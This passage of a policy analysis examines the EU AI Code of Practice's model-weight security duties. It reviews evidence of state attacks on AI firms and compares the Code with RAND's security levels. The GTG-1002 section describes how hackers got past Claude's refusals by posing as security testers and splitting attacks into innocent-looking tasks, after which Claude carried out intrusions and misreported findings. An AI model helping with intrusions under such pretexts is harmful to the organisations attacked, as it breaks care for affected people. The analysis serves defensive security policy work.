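The more companies the chapter covers, the more often the conditional duty is likely to differ from a universal one. The drafters assumed about 5 to 15 providers. If they were right, nearly all of those providers would have models near the frontier and should expect states to be interested. But Soder and Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models already exceeded the AI Act's computing threshold, and the drafters warned that there could be hundreds within a few years. In a group that large, some providers could argue credibly that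 no government would target them. The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one removes some of these companies, but not all.

### A government team with a small budget

Suppose a ministry gives ten hackers EUR 800,000 and six months to steal a model, but no intercepted communications, secret software flaws or help from spies. They are almost exactly as capable as the Code's non-state external threats, but they fall outside that class because they work for a state.

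If the Code requires every provider to name state-sponsored attackers, the security goal must cover them. If the duty is conditional, the goal must cover them once the provider should expect them. That will probably happen earlier for small state attacks than for a major intelligence operation, because a government can fund many small attempts. If a provider only has to consider state-sponsored attackers, it can leave them out. It would then have to plan for ten private hackers but not for ten equally capable government hackers, which makes no sense as a security rule.

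The omission would matter most after a theft. If the ministry's team stole a company's weights, the company could say that its goal never covered states, even though its defences had failed against the strength of attack it had promised to withstand. The third draft's wording, "non-state-level adversaries", would have avoided this problem because it described the attackers' strength. A provider can still avoid it by writing a goal that covers attackers of this strength "whoever they work for".

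### Criminals whom a state leaves alone

Suppose a criminal group works from a country whose police know about it but do nothing as long as it attacks only foreigners. If the government does not direct, pay or supply the group, the group is still a non-state actor. Every provider must then defend against it if its operations are comparable to those of ten professionals, whichever conclusion about states is right.

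Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a private group's conduct counts as a state's when the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Tolerating a group is not enough, although the state may breach a separate duty by failing to stop it. The Code doesn't refer to these rules, and a company doesn't need to apply them when planning its defences, but they also support the view that calling a tolerated gang "state-sponsored" would stretch the term.

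However, toleration makes the group stronger. Its members have little fear of arrest, so they can stay together for years, keep their servers running and return to a target after a failed attempt. The Code's figures of several months and EUR 1 million apply to a specific operation, and a group like this may exceed them because nobody interrupts it. It would then count as one of the "other expected threat actors" because of its strength, without anyone having to settle its relationship with the government.

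The case is harder if the security service lets the group continue on condition that it passes on anything interesting. The group might then steal the weights for ransom and give the service a copy. The operation is still "conducted by" criminals, so it remains in the non-state class even though a state ends up with the model. For the company's risk assessment, the state having the model matters more than the classification. The likely harm now includes whatever that government could do with the model, and the company cannot assume that the thief only wants money.

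Contractors who hack for a ministry by day and for themselves at night are even harder to classify. Because the glossary refers to the "specific operation", a provider has to classify each attack separately. The same people could be state-sponsored during the day and ordinary criminals at night, using the same servers and perhaps a software flaw that the ministry bought. The Code's description of non-state attackers includes "major pre-existing cyberattack infrastructure" without restricting its source, so using government-supplied servers does not exclude the night-time attack from that class. A stock of secret flaws might, because it would make the attackers considerably stronger than ten ordinary professionals.

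A victim may never learn whom its attackers worked for, so a security goal that classifies attackers only by affiliation is hard to test, and even harder to judge after a theft. Under Measure 6.1, a provider can describe the attackers it expects by their strength and methods, and add that some may work for a government.

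## Evidence that states try to steal AI models

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading model's weights. However, there is evidence of a suspected Chinese attempt to hack OpenAI's staff, state break-ins at large technology companies, and hacking by state-linked groups that used AI models to do most of the work.

### Attempts on AI companies

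In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a group called SweetSpecter, which it suspected was based in China, had emailed malware to OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. OpenAI said it had blocked the messages sent to work accounts. In May 2024, the security company Proofpoint had described a campaign that used the same malware against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation.

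This hacking attempt is the most direct public evidence, but it is fairly weak. The hackers apparently took nothing, and even amateurs can send malware by email. OpenAI also said only that it suspected the hackers were based in China, and hackers there don't necessarily work for the government.

In early 2023, a hacker with no known link to a state got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a staff forum, the New York Times reported in July 2024. He did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company's executives believed he was a private individual. Linwei Ding stole files about Google's AI chips, but a judge acquitted him of economic espionage.

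State-linked hackers have stolen specialised AI software. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a group it calls GTG-20006 took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. They also copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers.

Anthropic bases the Russian link on the group's methods and targets, a Russian-speaking operator, and public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This is better evidence than a suspected location, partly because Microsoft separately described the group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026. But a drone company is a much easier target than a leading AI developer, and the war in Ukraine gave Russia an unusually strong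 reason to want this software.

### State hackers inside technology companies

States have broken into large technology companies, which hold many of the most valuable models. RAND's examples of severe breaches include one at Google, which said in 2010 that an attack from China had taken some of its intellectual property. In March 2024, Microsoft said that the state-backed group Midnight Blizzard had used information from emails it had stolen earlier to reach some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft did not report a theft of weights. It is a Signatory, and its cloud hosts OpenAI's models.

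The security company CrowdStrike (2026) studied attacks on technology companies from April 2025 to March 2026. It attributed more than 58 percent of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions to groups linked to China. It also described several ways in which state-linked groups get in:

| Group | Country | What it did | Relevance to a company with valuable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp Panda | China | Exploited software flaws at North American technology companies and kept its access | A theft of weights could begin the same way |
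| Murky Panda | China | Tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations, mostly American | The targets were too varied to show a particular interest in AI |
| Famous Chollima | North Korea | Got its people hired at technology companies under false pretences, mainly to earn money for the regime | The same method could put a spy near the weights |
| Stardust Chollima | North Korea | Tampered with Axios, a free software package with 100 million downloads a week | A company can let the attacker in through a routine software update |

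These cases show that state hackers can break into companies similar to AI developers, but not that they were looking for models. CrowdStrike infers that AI is "likely a high-value target" from China's aim of technological self-sufficiency. In its press release for the study, CrowdStrike (2026) goes further, saying that groups linked to China are stepping up their spying to steal AI capabilities they cannot build fast enough themselves. The longer summary gives no example of a stolen model, and CrowdStrike sells protection against these groups.

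According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), intrusions by attackers who deliberately targeted cloud systems rose by 37 percent in 2025, and by 266 percent among state-linked groups. These figures have a similar weakness, because without the number of intrusions, the second could mean a rise from 3 to 11 or from 300 to about 1,100. The increase is still relevant to AI companies, because many of them train and run their models in the cloud.

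### GTG-1002 and the use of Claude for hacking

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

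The hackers got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for a weakness, wrote a program to exploit it, and reported back. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

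After the break-in, Claude collected passwords and tested where they worked. At one technology company, it searched the databases for proprietary information and sorted the results by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own, with people choosing the targets and approving the main steps. The hackers mostly used freely available security tools, and they appear to have passed their access to other teams afterwards.

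Claude also mistakenly claimed to have working passwords and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check everything it reported.

GTG-1002 used Claude through Anthropic's online service and did not steal its weights, so Anthropic could ban the group's accounts once it found them. The case is therefore evidence of what a state-backed team can do with a leading model, and of why it might want a copy that nobody can switch off. Technology companies were among the targets, which makes the case somewhat more relevant to theft, but Anthropic did not name them or say whether any held valuable models.

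The evidence for the state link is hard to assess. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company made the attribution with "high confidence", but the company's full report does not set out the evidence or include technical traces, such as server addresses, that outsiders could check. The choice of targets and the division of work between teams fit an intelligence operation, but a contractor who sells stolen secrets might work the same way.

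Such attributions are getting harder. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because criminals and lone hackers now use the same AI-driven methods as states.

### Copying models through customer accounts

American officials' most specific warnings about AI companies concern distillation. According to WYSU (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" on 23 April 2026 of distilling American models on an industrial scale. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies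 believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Two days later, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is more than nine times the total it had published in February for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together.

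The agencies' support makes it more credible that the copying took place, but a government's awareness of it is only weak evidence of state involvement. A government can know what its companies are doing without directing, paying or supplying them. A congressional committee used the vague term "state-adjacent" for this conduct, in a report quoted by ASIS International. In written testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) forecast that such methods, taken to their limit, would involve substantial support from China's national security services.

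Chinese companies value American models enough to run thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill them, but this does not show that anyone has tried to steal the weights. A company that can learn most of what it wants from a model's answers has less reason to try. A provider can cite these warnings as evidence of motive, but not of break-ins.

### General warnings and the companies' own assessments

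Other official warnings concern computer networks in general. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and partner agencies warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were changing the software on large internet routers to keep long-term access, particularly in telecommunications, government, transport, hotel and defence networks. In October 2025, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported that state-aligned groups were stepping up their espionage in the EU, in sectors such as telecommunications, logistics and manufacturing. In April 2026, American, British and Australian agencies warned that hackers linked to China use networks of hijacked devices to hide their attacks (NSA, 2026).

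These warnings show that states maintain large hacking operations and that an attack may reach a provider from an ordinary-looking address, but not how likely a state is to target an AI company. An agency with secret evidence of attacks on AI companies might warn the targeted company privately, so the lack of a public warning is not very reassuring.

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. It said it was investing in stronger safeguards. The admission describes Anthropic's defences and does not show that the company expects such an attack. But a company that spends money to stop state hackers evidently thinks they are worth planning for, and would have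 trouble explaining a Security Goal that leaves them out.

### Operations that never become public

Nevo and colleagues argue that known cases understate the threat. They write that most advanced hacking groups remain in a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Published cases are therefore an especially poor guide to how often the strongest attackers strike. The researchers also expect states to have techniques that outside experts have not discovered.

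The argument that the public record understates state attacks is convincing, but it doesn't show by how much. Outsiders cannot check what the experts said about secret cases, and people who work on state attacks may be inclined to think such attacks are common. OpenAI's 2023 breach offers some independent support, because the company knew about it for more than a year before the public did. If attackers can keep access undetected for years, a theft in 2025 might not come to light until 2028.

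The lack of a confirmed theft should reassure a provider only to the extent that such thefts become public. Suppose a provider initially estimates a 20 percent chance that some state has already stolen a leading model. If a theft had a 90 percent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of a confirmed theft should lower the estimate to about 2 percent. If that chance was only 10 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent. By Nevo and colleagues' account, thefts by the most capable states are closer to the second case.

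There is also much more public evidence of states misusing AI models than of states trying to steal them. One reason may be that misuse is easier for providers to see. Anthropic found GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 because both used Claude, so it could see their activity on its own service. Monitoring that service would not reveal a hacker who entered a company's network without using its models.

### Whether open-weight models remove the motive

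One reason to doubt that states would steal weights is that anyone can download a good model for free. If the best open models are only four to seven months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, as AISI found, stealing a leading model might give a state a lead of only about half a year.

But half a year can matter a lot when models improve in jumps. For example, Mythos Preview could complete AISI's simulated attack, while the open model GLM-5.2 got only partway through.

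State hackers have also continued to use closed models. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 both chose Claude, even though Anthropic could monitor their requests and ban them, and they could have downloaded an open model instead. This suggests they found Claude better for their work. This evidence is biased, because Anthropic cannot see groups that use open models, and there may be many of them.

GTG-20006 seems to have operated effectively without stealing any model weights. It used AI at every stage, including a system of agents that rewrote its malware until security products stopped detecting it. Hackers who can rent access to the AI they need under a false name have little reason to attempt a difficult theft.

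That is less true of the strongest models. Anthropic found no cases of hackers using its Fable and Mythos models, which have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. A state that wanted those abilities would have to defeat the safeguards or steal the weights, so the safeguards probably make theft more attractive even though they reduce misuse.

Recent findings about encryption could make a stolen model much more valuable. In December 2026, the NSA called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials said that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. An intelligence service that holds such data would have reason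 to want the discoveries or a model that could reproduce them. Like other insights, the discoveries might be easier to steal than the model's weights.

The large size of model weights would not by itself stop a patient thief. Anthropic reports that GTG-20006 extracted hundreds of gigabytes from its victims and that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. An AI company that limits and monitors outgoing traffic should be harder to steal from.

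### What a provider of a leading model should expect

On this evidence, a company with one of the most capable models should expect states to try to get into its network, even without proof of an earlier theft. Suspected Chinese hackers have already targeted OpenAI's staff, state groups regularly attack technology companies, and the company's model may be able to do things that no downloadable model can.

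The evidence is strongest for moderate operations, such as phishing, stolen passwords, tampered software and planted employees. It is much thinner for the largest operations in RAND's OC5, which RAND says even the most advanced states carry out infrequently. A company could reasonably write a Security Goal that names state groups up to OC4 and explain why it does not yet expect an OC5 operation. That explanation would be much harder to defend if the company's model could break widely used encryption.

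A provider can look beyond published cases, because it has its own records of attempted break-ins and can ask the authorities for a briefing. That briefing may be incomplete. Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that the laboratories would need access to classified threat assessments. If the authorities refuse, the provider should not take that as a sign that no state is interested.

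### What a provider of a weaker model should expect

A smaller company's model may be well behind the leaders but still slightly better than the best downloadable one, so Commitment 6 applies. A state that wanted a powerful model would probably steal a better one or use an open one, so the company can reasonably argue that it does not expect 100 people to spend a year trying to steal its weights.

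A model provider should expect some state hackers, for the same reasons as any other technology company. Murky Panda tried passwords at hundreds of organisations in many sectors, and some groups linked to China break into technology companies to reach their customers. Such attackers may not be looking for model weights, but could copy them once inside. A security goal that covers state groups as capable as ten professionals would deal with most of this risk at little extra cost.

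A weaker model can also be worth more to a particular state than its general ability suggests. GTG-20006 wanted a drone's vision software because it was useful in a war, though it was not a frontier model. If the smaller company's model is unusually good at finding flaws in industrial control systems, or if a defence ministry is among its customers, the company should expect a more determined attacker than the model's general ranking would suggest.

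## The Code's security measures compared with RAND's levels

The Code's two classes of attacker, non-state outside attackers and insiders, closely match RAND's OC3, so the obvious level to compare with the Code is SL3, which is meant to stop OC3 attacks. But which attackers a company names is a separate question from how strong its defences must be. A company can set a goal of keeping out ten professional hackers and still have defences that they can get through.

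Appendix 4 of the European Commission's text lists 25 objectives, each with a method for achieving it. Four concern general network security, ten concern the weights and the software that can access them, four concern insiders, and seven concern testing and monitoring. The objectives on weights cover "unreleased" weights, which presumably include those of any model that a company offers only as an online service.

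RAND took part in the drafting process, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Several items in Appendix 4 look like shorter versions of items in RAND's benchmark lists.

### Where the measures fall on RAND's scale

The table compares the main items in Appendix 4 with RAND's benchmarks. Each benchmark includes everything from the levels below it, so the SL3 and SL4 columns list only what RAND adds at each level. 802.1x is a protocol that makes a device identify itself before it can join a network. Zero trust means checking every request for access, even from inside the network. Confidential computing protects data in use by processing it in a sealed part of the chip.

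| Subject | Appendix 4 | RAND SL2 | RAND SL3 | RAND SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Register of all devices and locations; alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Servers only; monitoring for stray copies | A few central locations; several people approve each full copy | Physically separate servers |
| Weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Confidential computing, when available |
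| Interfaces to the weights | Security review and hardening; few people with non-hardened access | Hardware security keys; relevant staff only | Hardened access for everyone | Specialised hardware; output limits built into it |
| Network access | 802.1x; zero trust, with no set standard | Zero trust, "Initial" standard | 802.1x; zero trust, "Advanced" standard | Zero trust, "Optimal" standard |
| Data centres | Required staff only; regular inspections | Guards; authorised people only | Two barriers at all times; frequent sweeps | More guards; no digital devices near the weights |
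| Insiders | Background checks on people who might reach the weights; training; integrity tests | Outside the level's definition | Checks on all staff; extensive screening every six months for those with access | Stricter programme; occasional integrity tests |
| Outside testing | Reviews if the company lacks expertise; frequent red-teaming "as appropriate" | Mandatory external review | Elite external team | Team experienced with intelligence services |
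| Suppliers | No objective | Security review of each supplier | Suppliers with possible access must be as secure as the company | Only approved software |
| Approval by two people | Not listed | Not listed | For changes to sensitive code | Plus a waiting period |
| Decoys (honeypots) | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Better ones, closely monitored |
| Independent layers of defence | Not listed | Not listed | Two | Four |
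| A model copying itself out | Sandboxes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Appendix 4 is closest to SL2. It includes some measures from SL3 and SL4, but it also has gaps that would keep a company below SL2.

Of the Code's measures, 802.1x matches SL3 most clearly, because RAND introduces it at that level. The Code's inspections of data centres for intruders and unauthorised devices also match SL3, but the Code requires only that they be "regular", while RAND suggests checking for intruders hourly and for devices monthly.

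The Code's Appendix 4 contains only two numerical requirements, 256-bit encryption and a check at least every six months on who has access to the weights. RAND gives many more. The Code requires "regular" software updates, while RAND's SL3 gives a company two days to install critical security updates on staff devices and seven days on production systems. The Code also requires a security team but doesn't specify its size, while SL3 requires at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger.

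The Code's register of weight copies partly matches RAND's measures. The register shows a company where its copies are, but the Code does not limit how many the company may keep. RAND's measures start at SL2, where companies keep weights off laptops and look for stray copies. At SL3, companies reduce the storage locations to a small number that they manage centrally.

### Hardened access to the weights

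Among the measures that appear to match, the most important difference is in the software staff use to access the weights. At SL3, RAND restricts copying of the weights even by authorised staff. Staff can use narrow functions that the security team has checked, or run their own code in an environment that releases very little data. They can also work freely in a room with no outside connections, where guards keep storage devices from coming in or out. RAND allows at most 100 people to run their own code in the restricted environment, 50 to work in the isolated room, and 20 to make copies of the weights.

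The Code also requires hardened interfaces, but one of its objectives is to limit the number of people with "non-hardened" access. Some people may therefore keep that access, and an OC3 group could gain it by taking over just one of their accounts.

The Code gives output limits as an example of hardening but sets no rate. RAND suggests limiting staff who run their own code to extracting less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year in total. In one of its examples, a server releases 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, because compressed copies can still work well. Stealing a copy ten times smaller would still take nearly 29 years.

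RAND's experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously hinder researchers. They also disagreed about whether the number of people with access to the weights needed to be reduced to the low tens. The Code's looser wording leaves both decisions to the provider.

### What SL3 includes and Appendix 4 leaves out

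The largest gap is in supplier security. Appendix 4 has no objective for the security of the companies whose software, equipment or services a provider uses. It requires background checks on contractors who might reach the weights, but these checks do not protect against malicious code in a supplier's product. RAND includes supplier measures at every level, starting at SL1 with a check on the reputation of important software. By SL3, the company secures its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and RAND cites an attack on the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling systems.

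Appendix 4 also does not require independent layers of defence. RAND calls two layers independent if each should still protect the weights after the other has failed completely. A company tests them separately, and a failure of either counts as a failure of the whole system. At SL3, companies must assume that attackers can exploit an unknown software flaw or have an insider's access, so a single strong barrier is not enough.

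Under a related SL3 measure, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, including the code that controls access to the weights, and the company must make sure nobody can bypass this rule. This helps against a disgruntled engineer and against a hacker who has taken over an engineer's account. The Code's insider measures include no equivalent.

The Code requires frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks) "as appropriate", which a company's own staff could carry out. At SL3, RAND expects an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee logins for testing insider attacks. The Code requires outside reviews only if a provider's own expertise is inadequate, and the provider is the first to judge that. RAND requires an outside review at SL2, so the Code falls below SL2 on this point.

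Honeypots matter less. They are decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it. RAND includes them at SL3 but notes that many experts consider them ineffective, so a company without them could still have a good case that it meets that level.

### What the Code includes beyond SL3

Appendix 4 includes two measures that RAND introduces only at SL4. One is confidential computing, which keeps decrypted weights inside a sealed part of the chip. Encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an attacker who controls the computer can then read them. RAND adds conditions, for example that the sealed part should run only approved code and that this code should never output the weights. The Code requires the chip to prove that it is running in this protected mode, but does not include RAND's other conditions.

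RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use with AI chips. The versions available then did not protect against physical attacks. These limitations may be why the Code's drafters added "as appropriate". A provider would need newer evidence to give the same reason now, because RAND expected the technology to become feasible soon.

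The other SL4 measure is integrity testing of staff. The Code requires it "periodically" and without any qualifier, while RAND suggests it "occasionally" and only at SL4. RAND found it unclear how well such tests predict misconduct, although some kinds of test deter it.

The Code also requires checks on training data and sandboxes around models, which address threats outside RAND's scale. Some of RAND's measures would still make it harder for a model to escape. For example, an output limit slows down a model as much as a person. At SL4, RAND recommends running a test program beside the weights that tries to copy itself and contact the internet, roughly as a model trying to escape would.

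These extra measures do not make up for the missing ones. RAND warns that strong security against one kind of attack does not compensate for weak security against another. For example, sealed chips and a lack of supplier checks do not average out to a level between SL1 and SL4.

### One attack on two companies

Suppose ten criminals spend six months trying to steal a one-terabyte model. Company A uses only the methods in Appendix 4 and has decided that confidential computing is not appropriate for its model. Company B has implemented RAND's full SL3 benchmark.

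The group breaks into a small firm whose monitoring program runs on the target's computers, and hides a back door in the program's next update. No measure in Appendix 4 is aimed at this kind of attack, and company A helps the attackers by installing updates promptly. Its intrusion detection software may notice the back door, but the group has had months to test the program against common security products. Company B has required the firm to match its own security, because the firm's code could reach sensitive material. The SL3 benchmark could therefore stop the attack at the start. If the firm's defences fail, company B also installs the compromised update.

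The attackers now control an engineer's laptop. Both companies use multi-factor authentication, so a stolen password would not be enough, but the attackers can wait until the engineer logs in and then act through his account. This is harder at company B, where he must use a physical security key again before any sensitive action if he last authenticated more than about a minute earlier. RAND already includes this measure at SL2.

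At company A, the engineer may be one of the few people with non-hardened access to the weights. If so, the attackers can read the weights through his account. At company B, he can use the weights only through a restricted interface. To read them, the attackers would have to change the interface's code, and a second person would have to approve the change.

The attackers at company A then copy the weights to one of the company's own servers, which they also control. Appendix 4 requires an alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, but this server is managed, so the copy triggers no alert. Moving a terabyte out of the network takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Company A's detection software and security team have that time to notice the transfer and cut it off, and Appendix 4 is most likely to stop the attack at this stage. At company B, the output limit would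 make the same transfer take decades, even if nobody noticed it.

Confidential computing would protect company A much better. If its chips ran only approved code that never output the weights, the attackers could not read the weights even through the engineer's account. Company A might then be better protected than company B against a group that used an unknown software flaw to take over the server running the model.

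The example also begins with a supplier, and Appendix 4 is weakest on suppliers. If the group had started with a phishing email, both companies would have had email filters and staff training. The difference would still appear once the attackers had an engineer's account.

### Why the list does not settle the level

Company A has used every method in Appendix 4 that it considers appropriate, but it has probably not complied with the Code, because its measures must also meet its Security Goal. If ten professionals could steal the weights by the route described above, the company must add a measure that blocks that route, such as stricter supplier checks, approval by two people or an output limit on every account. SL3 measures that are missing from Appendix 4 can therefore become necessary for a particular company without becoming general requirements.

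The AI Office would therefore have to show that company A's measures do not stop the attackers named in the company's goal, for example by describing a plausible attack that would succeed by getting past a single barrier. The lack of a second layer of defence would not be enough for an objection. Showing this is harder than checking measures against a list, though the company's Model Report should give the AI Office a starting point.

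Other parts of the text allow a provider to do less than the list suggests. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, wrote that the chapter includes "mandates to address cyber and physical security, insider risks". That is a fair description of the objectives, but five of the 25 methods contain the words "as appropriate". They are encryption in storage and transport, confidential computing, external reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report security flaws). The sentence on encryption contains both "always" and "as appropriate".

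The qualifier may also spare a provider from giving the justification that the Code requires for alternatives to listed methods. A provider that decides confidential computing is not appropriate can argue that it has not replaced a listed method. However, it still has to meet the objective of preventing unauthorised access to the weights while they are in use. It also has to describe all its security measures, so the AI Office could notice that confidential computing is missing and ask why.

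A company that replaces several of the listed methods with alternatives can also end up better protected than one that follows them all. For example, it might keep weights only on isolated computers instead of relying on alerts when someone copies them. The Code's recitals encourage such changes if a provider can show that they achieve equal or better results more efficiently.

The wording of the objectives is not a reliable guide to the RAND level either. Seven of them call for the "prevention" of something, such as unauthorised access to the network. Read literally, this is more than any company can guarantee, and more than RAND expects at SL3, where a system can "likely" stop the attackers. Another eight call only for the "reduction" of a risk, including the theft of weights through interfaces. But a company could not argue that a tiny reduction is enough, because it also has to meet its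 goal.

RAND's own list is not a definitive test of the level either. Its experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 benchmark should be slightly stricter, some slightly looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. RAND suggests using a benchmark to check whether a company's security consistently falls short of what experts expect. One missing item may mean only that the company has solved the problem differently, but several missing items in the same area, such as suppliers, are stronger evidence that it has not reached the level.

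### What "the Code requires SL3" can mean

Every Signatory subject to Commitment 6 must plan for attackers much like those that define SL3. The Code can also reasonably be read as requiring roughly the result that SL3 describes, because the measures have to meet the goal. However, RAND's definition requires that a system can "likely" stop the attackers, while the Code gives no probability, and the Code's insider class is wider than RAND's.

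The Code does not require providers to meet RAND's SL3 benchmark. The third draft required SL3 or an equivalent, but the drafters dropped this. A provider may comply without honeypots, a second independent layer of security or an elite outside red team if it can show that its other measures stop the attackers its security goal covers.

A company cannot claim SL3 just because it has completed Appendix 4, since a criminal group might still get past its security, as it could at company A. To claim SL3, the company would need evidence from tests against attackers as capable as such a group, including attacks through suppliers and through an employee's account.

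A company that has reached SL3 might not comply with the Code either, because it may still lack sandboxes for its models, checks for tampering in its training data, integrity tests for its staff, and confidential computing where appropriate. RAND also did not design SL3 to stop state attackers as strong as OC4, which matters if the company should expect them.

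## Whether AI companies can withstand state attackers

A company with a leading model should expect attacks from state hackers. On the best reading of the Code, it must then name them in its Security Goal and build defences that meet the goal. But some security experts doubt that any private company can keep out a determined intelligence service. If they are right, the Code on that reading would require something no private company can do, which would be a good reason to read it more narrowly.

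### What SL4 and SL5 demand of a company

SL4 is meant to stop most OC4 operations. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 of these a year. SL5 is meant to stop most OC5 operations, the handful that the strongest states treat as top priorities.

SL4 reduces a company's productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. At critical points the company can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware, so it must build safeguards into special hardware and may have to rearrange its data centres. The security team needs the power to overrule other departments. The company also vets its investors, because a state could gain influence through them.

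At SL5, the company needs eight independent layers of defence, up from four at SL4. It keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised, and software and hardware come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. If something breaks on the isolated network, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if this slows the repair.

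*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what this would mean in practice. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Its design keeps the weights in an "enclave", a small protected network inside a single building. Code may run there only after the company has tested and signed it, so researchers cannot type in commands and see what happens. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and wireless devices are banned.

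A physical limit also restricts how much data can leave the enclave, so staff must carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives. This could prevent a company from training one model across several sites, because the computers at each site normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that sites could instead exchange drives once a day for some kinds of training. Outside the enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues allow AI models to run experiments on confined machines without a full human review of the code.

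### What RAND thought possible in 2024

In 2024, RAND wrote that companies could not yet protect internet-connected models against the most capable attackers. It thought that developing and installing the necessary measures might take about five years, and doubted that this would happen unless someone pushed for it. It expected companies to need help from the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place. But it thought companies could take most of the steps it considered urgent, such as giving fewer people access to the weights, within about a year.

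RAND did not say SL4 was impossible, but its experts disagreed deeply about both levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most.

Companies struggle alone partly because states can collect secret software flaws in ways that private groups cannot, and a company cannot fix flaws it doesn't know about. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, gives the example of Chinese rules that require researchers and organisations with any presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them on to its hacking units (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

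Staff are another weakness. Nevo asked listeners to imagine a company that gives 50 people full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that each person won't steal them. The chance that none would is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves about a 64 percent chance that at least one would.

Requiring two people to approve every sensitive action reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least two of the 50 are willing to steal is still about 26 percent. The real risk should be lower, because the two would have to find each other and work together unnoticed, though a foreign service that recruited both could introduce them. The 2 percent figure is only an illustration. A company could reduce the risk by giving fewer people full access.

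### What has changed since 2024

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 data centres and argues that companies or governments could build them today with proven technology. "Inference" means running a finished model to get answers from it. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods for the most critical components, mathematically proving that each one does what its designers intended.

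This design does not show that AI companies in general can now reach SL5. It covers running a model, but not how a company would protect the weights during training. Its limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access also make it unsuitable for many ordinary uses. For example, a chatbot company that updates its software every week would have to change its business to use it. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and the next step is detailed design and prototyping.

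The SL5 Task Force has made progress on a standard, but its target date may have slipped. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said the group wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner. By March 2026, the target was 2028 or 2029. A company that then decided to switch to SL5 would need up to six months to do so.

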